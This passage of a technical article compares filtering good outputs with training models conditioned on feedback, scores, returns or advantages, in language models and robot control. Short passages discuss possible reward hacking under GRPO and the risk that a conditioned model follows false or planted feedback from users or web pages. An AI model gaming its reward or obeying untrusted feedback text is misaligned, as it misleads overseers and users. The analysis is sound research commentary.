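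1. Draw a positive comment from a pool and place it before the prompt.
2. Sample answers from the current model.
3. Have the critic write a fresh comment on each answer.
4. Train the model to produce each answer after its fresh comment.

The new comment on an output replaces the comment used to prompt it. If the model is prompted with "correct and clear" but writes a wrong answer, that answer goes into the training data with the comment that it is wrong. Training thus teaches the model where its attempts at a correct answer fail, without discarding any outputs.

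### Offline, filtering stays slightly ahead

Luo and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and used about 251,000 mathematics problems, with a separate dataset for general reasoning. They compared their method with RFT in the offline stage and GRPO in the online stage.

| Average accuracy (percent) | Stage | Five mathematics tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
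| Base model | | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| RFT | offline | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy | offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO from the base model | online | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| RFT, then GRPO | online | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, then bootstrapping | online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The offline rows compare training on labeled good and bad answers with training on good answers only, and filtering leads on both sets of tests. The mathematics gap is less reliable than it looks because most of it comes from AIME 2024, a contest set of 30 problems, where RFT scored 13.3 percent and the feedback-conditional policy 7.5, a difference of fewer than two problems. In general reasoning, RFT led on all three tests, including by 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions that neither method trained for, the feedback-conditional policy led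 with 38.6 percent to RFT's 37.5. Overall, adding the incorrect answers and the comments did not improve accuracy over training on the correct answers alone.

Bootstrapping then raised the mathematics average by almost ten points, to 0.3 points above GRPO. This shows that the method can perform about as well as a strong form of reinforcement learning, but it is little evidence about whether the method beats filtering, because the online stage has no filtering baseline. GRPO's score can't serve as that baseline because GRPO is a negative-gradient method. A version of RFT that sampled new answers every round and kept the correct ones might have gained as much.

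The 0.3-point difference means little, because solving one more AIME problem in every run would raise the five-test average by about 0.7 points. Training settings mattered more than the choice of method. Bootstrapping reached 35.3 percent with 512 prompts per round and one update after each round, compared with the 38.7 percent in the table with 2,048 prompts and four updates.

Luo and colleagues say their method needs no verifier, conversion to scores or data filtering, but their experiment used all three to some degree. The critic, GPT-5-nano, saw the correct final answer while writing its comments. In the offline stage, the researchers dropped problems on which all eight sampled answers were right or all were wrong, and used correctness to pick two answers for each remaining problem. They used the critic's scores to decide which comments belonged in the positive pool. The comparison with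 GRPO is fair because GRPO was trained on scores from the same critic, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the right answer is unknown.

### How much do the words contribute?

The comments in this experiment were deliberately vague. The critic had instructions to describe each answer using only adjectives and adverbs, without mentioning where it went wrong. A comment could therefore call answer D wrong but concise, but couldn't point to the last multiplication. The comments were kept general because the developer has to place a positive comment before a question that nobody has answered yet, and only a general comment fits every question. As a result, the experiment doesn't show whether a model learns more from comments that locate an error than from labels.

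The quality of the comments' wording had a moderate effect. When Luo and colleagues replaced the reviewer-style comments with ones in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I think you are right, but your solution is really long", bootstrapped accuracy fell from 35.3 to 32.8 percent. That is still 5.8 points above the base model, and user comments are far cheaper to collect. Their ablations lack the obvious control, a version with a bare good or bad token in place of the comment, so the gain could come from the words or simply from conditional training with fresh samples. No one has established theoretically when verbal feedback makes learning more efficient, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* lists this lack of formal guarantees among the field's main gaps.

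One comparison shows that it matters a great deal whether the model is given the comment as input or trained to write it. In critique fine-tuning, a method from earlier in 2025, the model is given a question and an answer and learns to write the critique. When Luo and colleagues tried this with their vague comments, the average over the five mathematics tests fell to 9.1 percent, a third of the base model's score. Critique fine-tuning can work well with detailed critiques, but with comments like "unclear and incomplete" the model mostly learns to write a few stock adjectives, while the feedback-conditional policy still learns to write solutions.

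The scores GPT-5-nano gave the GRPO model kept rising after the model's accuracy had leveled off. Its scores for the feedback-conditional policy, which was equally accurate, rose less. Luo and colleagues read this as a sign that the feedback-conditional policy avoids reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without doing the task better. The pattern fits that reading, but it would also appear if GRPO had improved real qualities that accuracy doesn't measure, such as clarity. They did not check which explanation was correct.

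### Can a model combine qualities it has only seen apart?

A comment can name several qualities at once, so Luo and colleagues hope that a model trained on comments can combine the correctness of one flawed answer with the conciseness of another. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list. The reference policy rarely writes one that is both correct and concise, so the data contain very few purely positive comments, and a filter that required both qualities would keep almost no examples.

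The formula for the posterior limits this hope because it multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy, so an output that the reference policy never writes stays at zero however well it would suit the comment. The formula does allow a large increase for rare outputs. If the reference policy writes the ideal function 1 percent of the time, eight samples will miss it in about 92 percent of cases, but a model that has learned what "correct" and "concise" mean could still write it often. If no output in the data for any prompt earned the comment "correct and concise", however, the training objective doesn't constrain what the model writes after that comment, and the result depends on how the model generalizes.

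The experiments test something easier, because the comments that Luo and colleagues gave their offline model on MATH500 came from the pool it had trained on. The model followed them, at least for style. When the comment called the answer correct but verbose "with superfluous code", 74.3 percent of answers contained code, compared with 22.7 percent under the fully positive comment, but accuracy fell from 68.5 to 53.9 percent. When the comment described a correct and readable but verbose solution, answers grew by about a fifth and accuracy fell to 61.1 percent.

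Both of those comments specified a correct answer. If the model had learned correctness separately from style, its accuracy should have held up when the style changed. Under the exact posterior, wrong answers would have had near-zero probability in both cases, since the critic knew the right result. Code and failure probably went together in the reference policy's answers. Under a thoroughly negative comment, 55.6 percent of the model's answers contained code. The model seems to have linked the mention of code to the kind of answer that usually contains it, including the mistakes, whereas recombination requires it to treat the two qualities separately.

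The clearest failure of the online stage came from comments that praised short answers. When the pool contained them, the model wrote shorter answers, the critic called those answers concise, and training on them made the next round shorter still. Average length kept falling and the loss became unstable. Luo and colleagues solved this by leaving comments about length out of the pool used for bootstrapping, even though their own illustration asks for a correct and concise answer. Answers then grew steadily longer, as they do under GRPO.

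To test recombination properly, a developer would remove every answer that is both correct and concise from the training data, train a model on the remaining answers and their comments, prompt it for both qualities, and compare the results with those from filtering for correctness alone. Luo and colleagues did not run this test. Until someone does, recombination remains a plausible hope based on an analogy with image generators.

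### What happens when the comment is wrong?

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained with critiques in its context may learn to follow any critique, even an incorrect one. The survey connects this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give way to a user's opinion even when the user is wrong.

Wrong comments can harm a feedback-conditional policy during training, when a critic may praise a wrong answer. Filtering has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues require the feedback to be non-deceptive, and they gave their critic the correct result, so errors about correctness were probably rare. They did not test what happens when some of the comments are false.

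The second point applies only to conditioning, because filtering doesn't train a model to change its answer when a line in the prompt describes that answer as bad. The feedback-conditional policy is trained to do this. Its performance on MATH500 collapsed when it was given a thoroughly negative comment describing an incoherent answer. The criticism was unjustified, since the model had not answered yet, but the model followed it and produced an incoherent answer. This can't happen by accident if the developer controls the comment. It becomes a risk when feedback comes from users, web pages or other programs, so the survey calls for ways to verify the source of feedback before a model acts on it.

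### Feedback during training, none in use

Several methods use written feedback during training but don't need it when the model is in use. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model writes an answer, reads feedback on it and writes an improved version. Training then teaches the model to produce the improved version from the prompt alone. *MulFeRL* (2026) applies verbal feedback to failed samples, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer to a prompt fails.

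Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, provide the most useful comparison with filtering. Their method, SDPO, doesn't ask the model for a new answer. It has the model reread its old one with the feedback in context, and compares the probability of each token with and without that feedback. Token $y_t$ receives the weight

$$A_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

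Suppose answer D comes with the comment that the last step multiplies by the number of pens instead of the price. The first sentence is about as plausible with the comment as without it, so its tokens get weights near zero. If the "3" in "4 × 3" has a probability of 0.5 without the comment and 0.05 with it, its weight is $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training makes it less likely after the question alone. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't penalize the correct first step along with the mistake. It still applies a negative gradient, but to single tokens, so its success is evidence that written feedback on failures is informative and doesn't show whether labeled failures are worth imitating.

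Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as the feedback. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while GRPO raised it to 41.2 percent. For a filtering baseline, they had the initial model write new answers with the feedback in its context, then fine-tuned it on only the successful ones. This baseline reached 42.7 percent, slightly more than GRPO, so written feedback can also improve filtering by helping the model produce better candidates. SDPO's lead over this baseline has more than one possible cause, because SDPO kept sampling from the model as it improved, while the baseline trained only on the initial model's answers.

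Their ablation varied the content of the feedback, which could include a successful answer to the same problem if the model had found one in the same batch. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 percent with a successful answer alone, and 48.3 percent with both. As in Chain of Hindsight, showing a good answer next to a bad one helped at least as much as written feedback on the bad one, and here combining the two worked better than either alone.

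These methods require a model that can make sense of feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to a small margin on the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the older Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to weak in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without further training. A small model given its answer and an error message often can't tell which token the message is about, so the token weights it computes are mostly noise.

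## Do the two approaches learn the same thing?

In Luo and colleagues' offline experiments, filtering and conditional training scored within two points of each other. Probability theory gives a reason to expect a small gap. With a pass-or-fail label, unlimited data and a model large enough to fit it, both methods learn the same distribution of outputs, so the bad examples add nothing. Conditional training can do better or worse than filtering only when real training departs from these conditions.

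### The distribution both methods learn

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference policy answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, and let $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ be the probability that this output gets a good evaluation. If outputs are graded against an answer key, $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ is either 0 or 1, but if human raters disagree, it can be anywhere in between.

Filtering keeps an output with probability $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. Each output's share of the kept samples is therefore

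$$\frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y')},$$

and SFT on those samples moves the model toward this distribution. The denominator is the reference policy's pass rate on the prompt, $p(\text{good} \mid x)$.

Conditional training learns the same kind of posterior distribution as the feedback-conditional policy. With the good token in place of a written comment, Bayes' rule gives

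$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)},$$

which is also the distribution of the samples that filtering keeps. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the version for control tasks. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on a return reweights each action of the reference policy by how likely that return is to follow it.

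Suppose the reference policy answers a new question with A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and raters approve of A 20 percent of the time, B 50 percent and C 90 percent. Multiplying each answer's probability by its approval rate gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to a pass rate of 0.43. Dividing each product by 0.43 gives new probabilities of about 0.23 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.42 for C. A model with these probabilities would be approved about 60 percent of the time. Filtering and conditional training both learn these probabilities, while training on all the answers without labels would reproduce the original ones and leave the pass rate at 43 percent.

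The gain depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The new pass rate equals the old one plus the variance of the approval rates divided by the old pass rate, or $0.43 + 0.072/0.43$ in this example. If raters liked all three answers equally, neither method would raise the pass rate.

### What has to fail for a difference to appear

Bad examples can change what the model does after the good token only through parameters that the good and bad contexts share. Without shared parameters, scarce data alone doesn't make the two approaches differ. Suppose the developer has 100 samples, of which 10 A's, 15 B's and 18 C's pass, and the model is a lookup table with separate entries for the good and bad tokens. Filtering estimates the probability of A as 10/43, and so does conditional training after the good token. The 57 failures only fill in the entries for the bad token, which nobody uses.

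In a neural network, the contexts share nearly all parameters. *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources* (2025) analyzes a simple case with $K$ Gaussian data sources that share some parameters. If a developer trains a separate model for each source, the bound on the average error grows as $\sqrt{Kd/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of parameters per source and $n$ is the number of samples. A joint model can estimate the shared parameters once, from all the samples.

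Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare the two methods using upper bounds on how far each falls short of its ideal policy. In these bounds, the error from limited data shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so keeping only the top tenth makes it about 1.8 times as large, other things being equal. But a conditioned policy has to represent both good and bad behavior, which may take a larger model and cancel some of the benefit of the extra data. The researchers don't know whether the bounds are tight, so the factor of 1.8 is only a rough guide. They expect conditioning to do better when low-return trajectories contain useful information about how to act in the environment.

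In conditional training, the model may also ignore the label, a failure that can't happen with filtering. It then learns the reference policy with no improvement, so its pass rate in the three-answer example is 43 percent. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, found this in simulated robots trained with labels that gave each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is expected to do than the reference policy's average from the same situation. Replacing the correct labels with random ones hardly changed the direction of training. Moving the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the robots' actions less than half as much as drawing new random noise did.

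A simple calculation suggests why this could happen in language models. A pass-or-fail label can reduce the average loss on a whole answer by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which is the loss on a single token predicted with probability 0.5. In an answer of several hundred tokens, that is a small part of the possible reduction in loss. This may be one reason Korbak and colleagues got better results with a label on every sentence.

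The mix of prompts also matters when the model doesn't fit every prompt perfectly. Easy prompts supply most of the good examples under both methods, but conditional training also trains the shared parameters on the failures from hard prompts, so hard prompts influence those parameters much more than they do under filtering. A developer can also give hard prompts more weight under filtering, as Tong and colleagues did with their rebalancing.

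### Graded labels and requests beyond the data

With pass-or-fail labels, developers have to choose the quality standard before training. If they train on scores or written comments instead, they can choose the standard when they use the model, whereas filtering requires another round of training for each new standard. For example, if the training answers are scored from 0 to 10, one conditionally trained model can respond to a request for an answer that rates a 6 or a 9.

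The two methods then aim at different distributions. Filtering at 6 keeps every answer that scores 6 or more. Conditioning on a score of 6 favors answers with that score, so it makes answers that score 9 less likely, as well as those that score 3. Zhou and Levine point out this drawback for conditioning on advantage, where the developer nearly always wants the best available action. A developer can avoid it by conditioning on the highest score, but few examples may have that score.

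A developer can also ask for an evaluation that no answer in the training data received, such as the comment "correct and concise" or a score of 10 when no answer scored above 8. Bayes' rule then gives zero divided by zero, so it doesn't define an answer. The network will still produce something, which might be better than anything in the data or might be nonsense. With filtering, a minimum score of 10 would leave the training set empty, and the developer would notice the problem immediately.

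Existing guarantees don't cover requests for returns absent from the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' error bound for finite data is inversely proportional to how often the requested return occurs, so the guarantee weakens for rare returns and disappears for ones that never occur. Policies can also miss targets that the data cover. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) tested policies conditioned on a reward and a safety cost, which is a running total of unsafe events. Depending on the task, the policies exceeded the requested cost, stayed needlessly far below it, or did both at different settings. Wachi and colleagues prove that the gap between requested and actual results shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories, apart from a small bias, but their proof assumes that the data cover the requested values.

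### Guidance amplifies the effect of the label

Guidance offers a way to go further without asking for an unseen score. It compares the model's predictions with and without the positive condition and amplifies the difference. Image generators already used this technique, under the name classifier-free guidance, when Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied it to choosing actions. Their method, CFGRL, aims at the distribution

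$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{good})}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{w},$$

where the power $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)/p(\text{good} \mid x)$, which is how much likelier this output is to pass than the reference policy's average output. A power of 0 gives the reference policy, and a power of 1 gives ordinary conditional training. Higher powers favor the better outputs more strongly. In the three-answer example, the probabilities change as follows.

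| Power $w$ | A | B | C | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 1 (filtering or conditional training) | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Repeated filtering can also produce the later rows. If the developer samples from the model in the second row, filters again and trains on what remains, each answer's original probability has been multiplied by its approval rate twice, which gives the row for power 2. Guidance produces the same row without new samples or training. However, a second round of filtering tests the new model's outputs, while guidance relies on ratios that the network learned from the old model's outputs.

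For a robot, the developer can't list every possible action and multiply the probabilities. CFGRL's policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action in a series of small steps, and the network predicts the direction of each step. Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding these directions, so at each step the program runs the network twice and combines the results:

$$v = v_{\text{no label}} + w\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{no label}}).$$

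Frans and colleagues randomly leave out the label in 10 percent of the training examples so that one network can make both predictions. Training does not use the power, so a developer can try several values of it on the finished model.

### When guidance guarantees an improvement

Frans and colleagues prove that reweighting the reference policy cannot lower its expected return if the weight on each action is bounded, never negative, and never falls as the action's advantage rises. For a single decision, such a weight moves probability toward actions that are at least as good. A standard policy improvement theorem extends the result to whole trajectories. If better actions are more likely to get the good label, the probability of that label raised to any power from 0 upward is a weight that meets these conditions.

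The proof assumes exact advantages and exact sampling. It only compares the new policy with the reference policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a power of 3 beats a power of 2. The result also depends on the evaluation. If a rater preferred confident nonsense, guidance would amplify that preference.

High powers also amplify errors in the network. Suppose the reference policy writes some meaningless answer 0.1 percent of the time, and the network wrongly gives it a probability of 1 percent after the good token. The ratio of these probabilities is 10. If we add this answer to the three in the table, its share rises from about 1 percent at power 1 to about 7 percent at power 2 and 30 percent at power 3. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, observed a similar problem on real robots. High powers pushed actions to the edge of what the model had learned and made the robots' movements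 too aggressive. They use moderate powers, such as 1.5 to 2.5, where guidance helps, and rely mainly on a stricter threshold for the good label during training.

### What CFGRL achieved

The clearest test of guidance used 24 simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, such as a place in a maze or an arrangement of blocks. Each training example was labeled with a state that the robot later reached, so the label recorded an outcome, not whether the action was good. Frans and colleagues compared guidance at power 3 with ordinary conditioning on the goal, which is power 1. Guidance raised the average success rate from 16.6 to 22.2 percent, with gains on 17 tasks, losses on 3 and no change on 4. The largest gains were on a giant maze, from 4 to 30 percent, and on a task of moving a cube using camera images, from 13 to 37 percent. Several of the other changes were smaller than the variation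 between training runs.

In a second set of 17 simulated tasks, a separately trained value function estimated each action's advantage, and actions were labeled good if their advantage was zero or more and bad otherwise. CFGRL had the best score, or tied for it, on 13 tasks. The baseline closest to filtering was advantage-weighted regression, which imitates every recorded action but gives better ones more weight. With the same kind of policy network, CFGRL did better than this baseline on 14 tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. Scores varied widely between the four training runs per task, with the standard deviation reaching 43 points on one maze. Frans and colleagues also picked the best power for each task, and did the same for the baselines' corresponding settings. These results show that guided conditioning is competitive with weighted imitation, but the comparison doesn't include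 plain filtering.

In theory, guidance shouldn't have made any difference on these 17 tasks. A hard threshold gives every action a weight of 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing. The same is true of a math answer that a checker always passes or always fails. But Frans and colleagues found that changing the power could improve performance, possibly because a trained network still gives bad actions some probability after the good label, and guidance reduces that probability. On the goal-reaching tasks, performance generally rose with the power but sometimes fell when the power was too high, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data.

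All of these experiments were in simulation. *STEAM* (2026) has since used CFGRL in a method for real-world robots, again using a threshold to set the good and bad labels.

### Can a filtered model use guidance too?

Guidance also works with filtering, even though filtering produces a single model with no label to switch off. The formula needs only two distributions. The filtered model supplies $p(y \mid x, \text{good})$, and the reference policy supplies $p(y \mid x)$. Zhou and Levine describe CFGRL as guidance between a policy trained on all the data and a "filtered policy" trained on the good part.

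In RFT, the reference policy is the model that generated the samples, so the developer already has it. Using it requires keeping two models in memory. Each step takes about as much computation as with a guided conditional model, which also has to run twice. A developer can also put both distributions in one network by training it on all outputs without a label and on the good outputs with a good token. CFGRL never uses the bad label when it chooses an action.

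Two separate models may work less well in practice than one shared network. When Frans and colleagues gave each label setting its own network, the policies generally did worse and benefited less from higher powers. They think the shared network does better because its predictions build on the same internal representations. This supports sharing parameters, but it doesn't show that the bad label helped, because the shared network also trained on examples with the label left out. Comparing it with a shared network trained without the bad label would separate the effect of the label from the effect of sharing.

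Some later methods do use the bad examples under their own label. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, starts from the model's prediction under the negative condition and pushes toward its prediction under the positive one. Zhou and Levine do something similar with numerical labels. They add the difference between a high-advantage and a low-advantage prediction to the unconditional prediction, so the method favors higher advantages without limit instead of aiming for a particular one.

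In the three-answer example, *ROVE*'s formula with a power of 2 would give C a probability of about 0.90 and raise the pass rate to 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for ordinary guidance at the same power. Ordinary guidance also reaches 86 percent at a power between 4 and 5, so the bad condition isn't strictly necessary even here. But a power that high would greatly amplify any mistake in the ratio, so the better choice in practice depends on which calculation is less affected by the network's errors. A developer who prefers filtering could also imitate *ROVE* by keeping the rejected outputs, which filtering normally discards, and training another model on them.

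## What do robot and control experiments show?

Researchers have compared filtering and conditional training for longest in control tasks, where the output is a trajectory of actions, usually evaluated by its return. In standard simulated tasks, plain conditioning on the return often did worse than filtering and caught up only after researchers gave good trajectories more weight. Both methods fail when a high return is mostly luck, so researchers working with real robots have recently labeled each action with its advantage. Conditioning on these labels has worked well, but the main experiments don't compare it with filtering on the same labels.

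### Asking for a return

Conditioning on the return became popular with *Decision Transformer*, which Chen, Lu and colleagues published in 2021. Their method writes each recorded trajectory as a sequence,

$$g_1, s_1, a_1, g_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

where $s_t$ is the state that the robot observes at step $t$, $a_t$ is its action, and $g_t$ is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict each action from the items before it. When the model is in use, the developer sets the first return-to-go to the return they want, and a program subtracts each reward as the robot earns it. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 3, the model sees 97 at the next step.

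In *RvS*, also from 2021, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues used a much simpler network. Its only inputs are the current state and the average reward per step that the robot should earn from then on. With careful tuning, it matched or beat the transformers.

Chen and colleagues also tested filtered behavior cloning, which they called percentile behavior cloning. On simulated walking and running tasks with plenty of data, it did about as well as Decision Transformer. On Atari games, where they used only 1 percent of the recorded play, it did much worse. They suggest that Decision Transformer generalizes better when data is scarce because it learns from every trajectory, including those far from the requested return.

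### Why plain conditioning lost on D4RL

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested both conditioned methods on nine datasets from D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories. The datasets cover three simulated bodies (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah") at three levels of quality. The medium data come from a policy with about a third of an expert's performance, and the medium-expert data add an equal amount from an expert. The replay data contain a policy's trajectories from while it was learning to reach the medium level, so most are poor.

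The table gives average scores, where 100 is expert performance. The scores for filtered behavior cloning, which used the best tenth of each dataset, match those in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021).

| Method | All nine datasets | Three replay datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered behavior cloning | 74.0 | 59.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 66.7 | 48.1 |
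| RvS | 64.6 | 47.1 |
| RvS with reweighting and regularization | 76.5 | 67.0 |

Plain conditioning lost mainly because Nguyen and colleagues set the target too high. They used an expert's return on every dataset, which is often far above anything in the data. RvS did badly with these targets, scoring −0.4 on the half-cheetah replay data, which is no better than acting at random. The original RvS experiments had avoided the problem by tuning the target for each environment. Tuning requires trying policies out, which a developer who has only recorded data can't do, but that developer can still use filtering because it doesn't need a target.

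Nguyen and colleagues made two changes. The first, reweighting, deals with the shortage of good trajectories. They sort the trajectories into 20 bins by return and draw from bin $b$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{f_b}{f_b + 0.01}\,\exp\left(-\frac{r^\star - r_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f_b$ is the bin's share of the trajectories, $r_b$ is its average return, $r^\star$ is the highest return in the dataset, and $\kappa$ is the distance from $r^\star$ down to the 90th percentile. The first factor stops crowded bins from dominating. A bin with 20 percent of the trajectories gets 0.95 and a bin with 1 percent gets 0.5, so each trajectory in the small bin comes up about ten times as often. The second factor favors high returns. A bin that is $\kappa$ below the best return keeps 37 percent of its weight, and one that is $3\kappa$ below keeps 5 percent.

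The second change, regularization, handles target returns higher than any in the data. During training, it takes the trajectories in the top 5 percent, raises the return in each label by a random amount so that it equals or exceeds the best in the dataset, and still trains the network to produce the recorded actions. Given an impossible target, the network then behaves as in the best trajectories. Reweighting alone improved performance at high targets, but performance still dropped soon after the target passed the highest return in the data. Adding regularization prevented that drop.

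Decision Transformer didn't collapse in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it could ignore an unfamiliar return because the return is a separate item in its input. Their suspicion was supported when they merged the return and the state into a single item and performance fell quickly at high targets. Ignoring the label is usually a fault in a conditioned model, but here it helped somewhat.

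Nearly two thirds of the total gain from the two changes came from two half-cheetah datasets, where plain RvS had scored 16.2 and −0.4. So most of the original deficit was a failure to respond sensibly to the requested return, which is weak evidence about whether low-return data are worth keeping. Reweighting is also a gradual form of filtering, but the corrected method still trains on some poor trajectories under their own labels. Its 7.3-point lead over filtering on the replay data suggests that these trajectories help when good ones are rare, as in the Atari result. That evidence is fairly weak, because the two scores come from different training code. A fairer test would use the same data weights with and without the return as an input.

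### When can a policy deliver the return it is asked for?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out when return conditioning gives a near-optimal policy, assuming unlimited data and a network that can fit it exactly. Their guarantee needs three conditions:

- The requested return has to occur in the data. From every starting state, at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories must achieve it.
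- The environment has to be nearly deterministic. At each step, the same action in the same state may lead to an unusual reward or next state with probability at most $\epsilon$. Random starting states do no harm.
- The target has to go down by each reward earned, as in Decision Transformer.

If a task has $H$ steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the policy's average return falls short of the request by at most

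$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

With no randomness, $\epsilon$ is zero and the policy achieves exactly the return the developer requests. The policy is then optimal if the developer requests the best achievable return and that return occurs in the data. However, even a little randomness can cause a large shortfall. For a task of 10 steps with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a return that one trajectory in ten achieves, the shortfall is bounded by 1.2 out of a maximum of 10. If only one trajectory in a hundred achieves that return, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum.

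The coverage condition is hard to meet even without randomness, because a return describes a whole trajectory. Suppose a robot has to reach a doorway and then a table. In one recording it takes 10 seconds to reach the doorway and 20 more to reach the table, and in another it takes 20 and then 10. Both take 30 seconds, so they can't be distinguished by filtering on return or by return labels. The best route combines the two fast halves and takes 20 seconds, but no trajectory in the data contains both. Researchers call combining parts of different trajectories stitching, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do it in general, even with unlimited data.

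Dynamic programming, an older family of reinforcement-learning methods, learns the value of individual steps and combines them, so it needs data on those steps but not complete good trajectories. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an $H$-step task without randomness in which return conditioning needs around $10^{H/2}$ trajectories to make the right first choice, or ten billion for 20 steps.

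In one analysis, filtered behavior cloning learns at a similar rate to return conditioning, and both can need far more data than dynamic programming. The researchers conclude that return conditioning is unlikely to be a general solution but shows promise in deterministic tasks with high-quality data.

### Rewarding luck

Randomness in the environment can make both methods perform worse than the policy that produced the data. Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1, while action B always gives 3. If the data contain 500 trajectories of each, about 50 of the A trajectories receive 10, and these have the highest returns in the dataset.

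A policy conditioned on a return of 10 always takes action A, because only A has ever produced that return. Training on only the top 5 percent of trajectories gives the same policy, because those are exactly the 50 trajectories that returned 10.

| How the developer uses the data | Share of action B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | 50% | 2.0 |
| Ask for a return of 10 | 0% | 1.0 |
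| Keep the top 5 percent | 0% | 1.0 |
| Keep the top half | 90% | 2.8 |
| Ask for a return of 3 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Use actions with positive advantage | 100% | 3.0 |

Conditioning on a lower return or filtering less strictly helps here, but the developer would have to know that the high returns were lucky. Sometimes no target return works, as in a case Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe where every return is either 0 or 1. Suppose, for example, that a good action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the reference policy picks it 10 percent of the time, while a bad action returns 1 with probability 0.1 and is picked the other 90 percent. Successes from each action then make up 9 percent of all trajectories, so a policy conditioned on success picks each action half the time, as does a policy trained only on the successes. The average return is then 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the reference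 policy and 0.9 for always picking the good action.

This second failure is milder because better actions always become more likely under a pass-or-fail evaluation. With graded returns, the action most likely to reach the top score can have a low average return.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba made the problem widely known in their 2022 paper *You Can't Count on Luck*, which shows that Decision Transformer and RvS fail in random environments. To fix this, they group trajectories by what the agent did, ignoring chance events, and label each trajectory with its group's average return. In the example, every A trajectory would get the label 1 and every B trajectory the label 3.

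Advantage labels work in a similar way. The reference policy earns 2 on average, so A has an advantage of −1 and B has an advantage of +1, whatever happened in a particular trajectory. A policy trained on all the data with these labels picks B when the developer asks for a positive advantage, and so does a policy trained only on the actions with positive advantage. Better evaluation fixes the problem for both methods, so the fix doesn't favor either one.

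Advantages can help with stitching too. Suppose the average time left at the doorway is 15 seconds. A trajectory that reaches the doorway in 10 seconds then has an expected total of 25 seconds instead of the usual 30, and one that finishes within 10 seconds of leaving the doorway beats the average by 5. Both fast halves get a positive label even though they come from different trajectories.

### Advantage labels on real robots

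The most ambitious test of advantage labels comes from the company Physical Intelligence. Amin and colleagues trained $\pi_{0.6}^*$, a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written command and produces a robot's movements. Their training method, RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
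2. A second network, the value function, trains on all the attempts so far.
3. The model trains on all the data, with a label on each action that says whether its advantage is above a threshold.

The value function predicts how the rest of an attempt will go from the current images. Each time step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large penalty, so the value is roughly minus the number of steps left until success. If $V(o_t)$ is the value at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward, the estimated advantage is

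$$\hat A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

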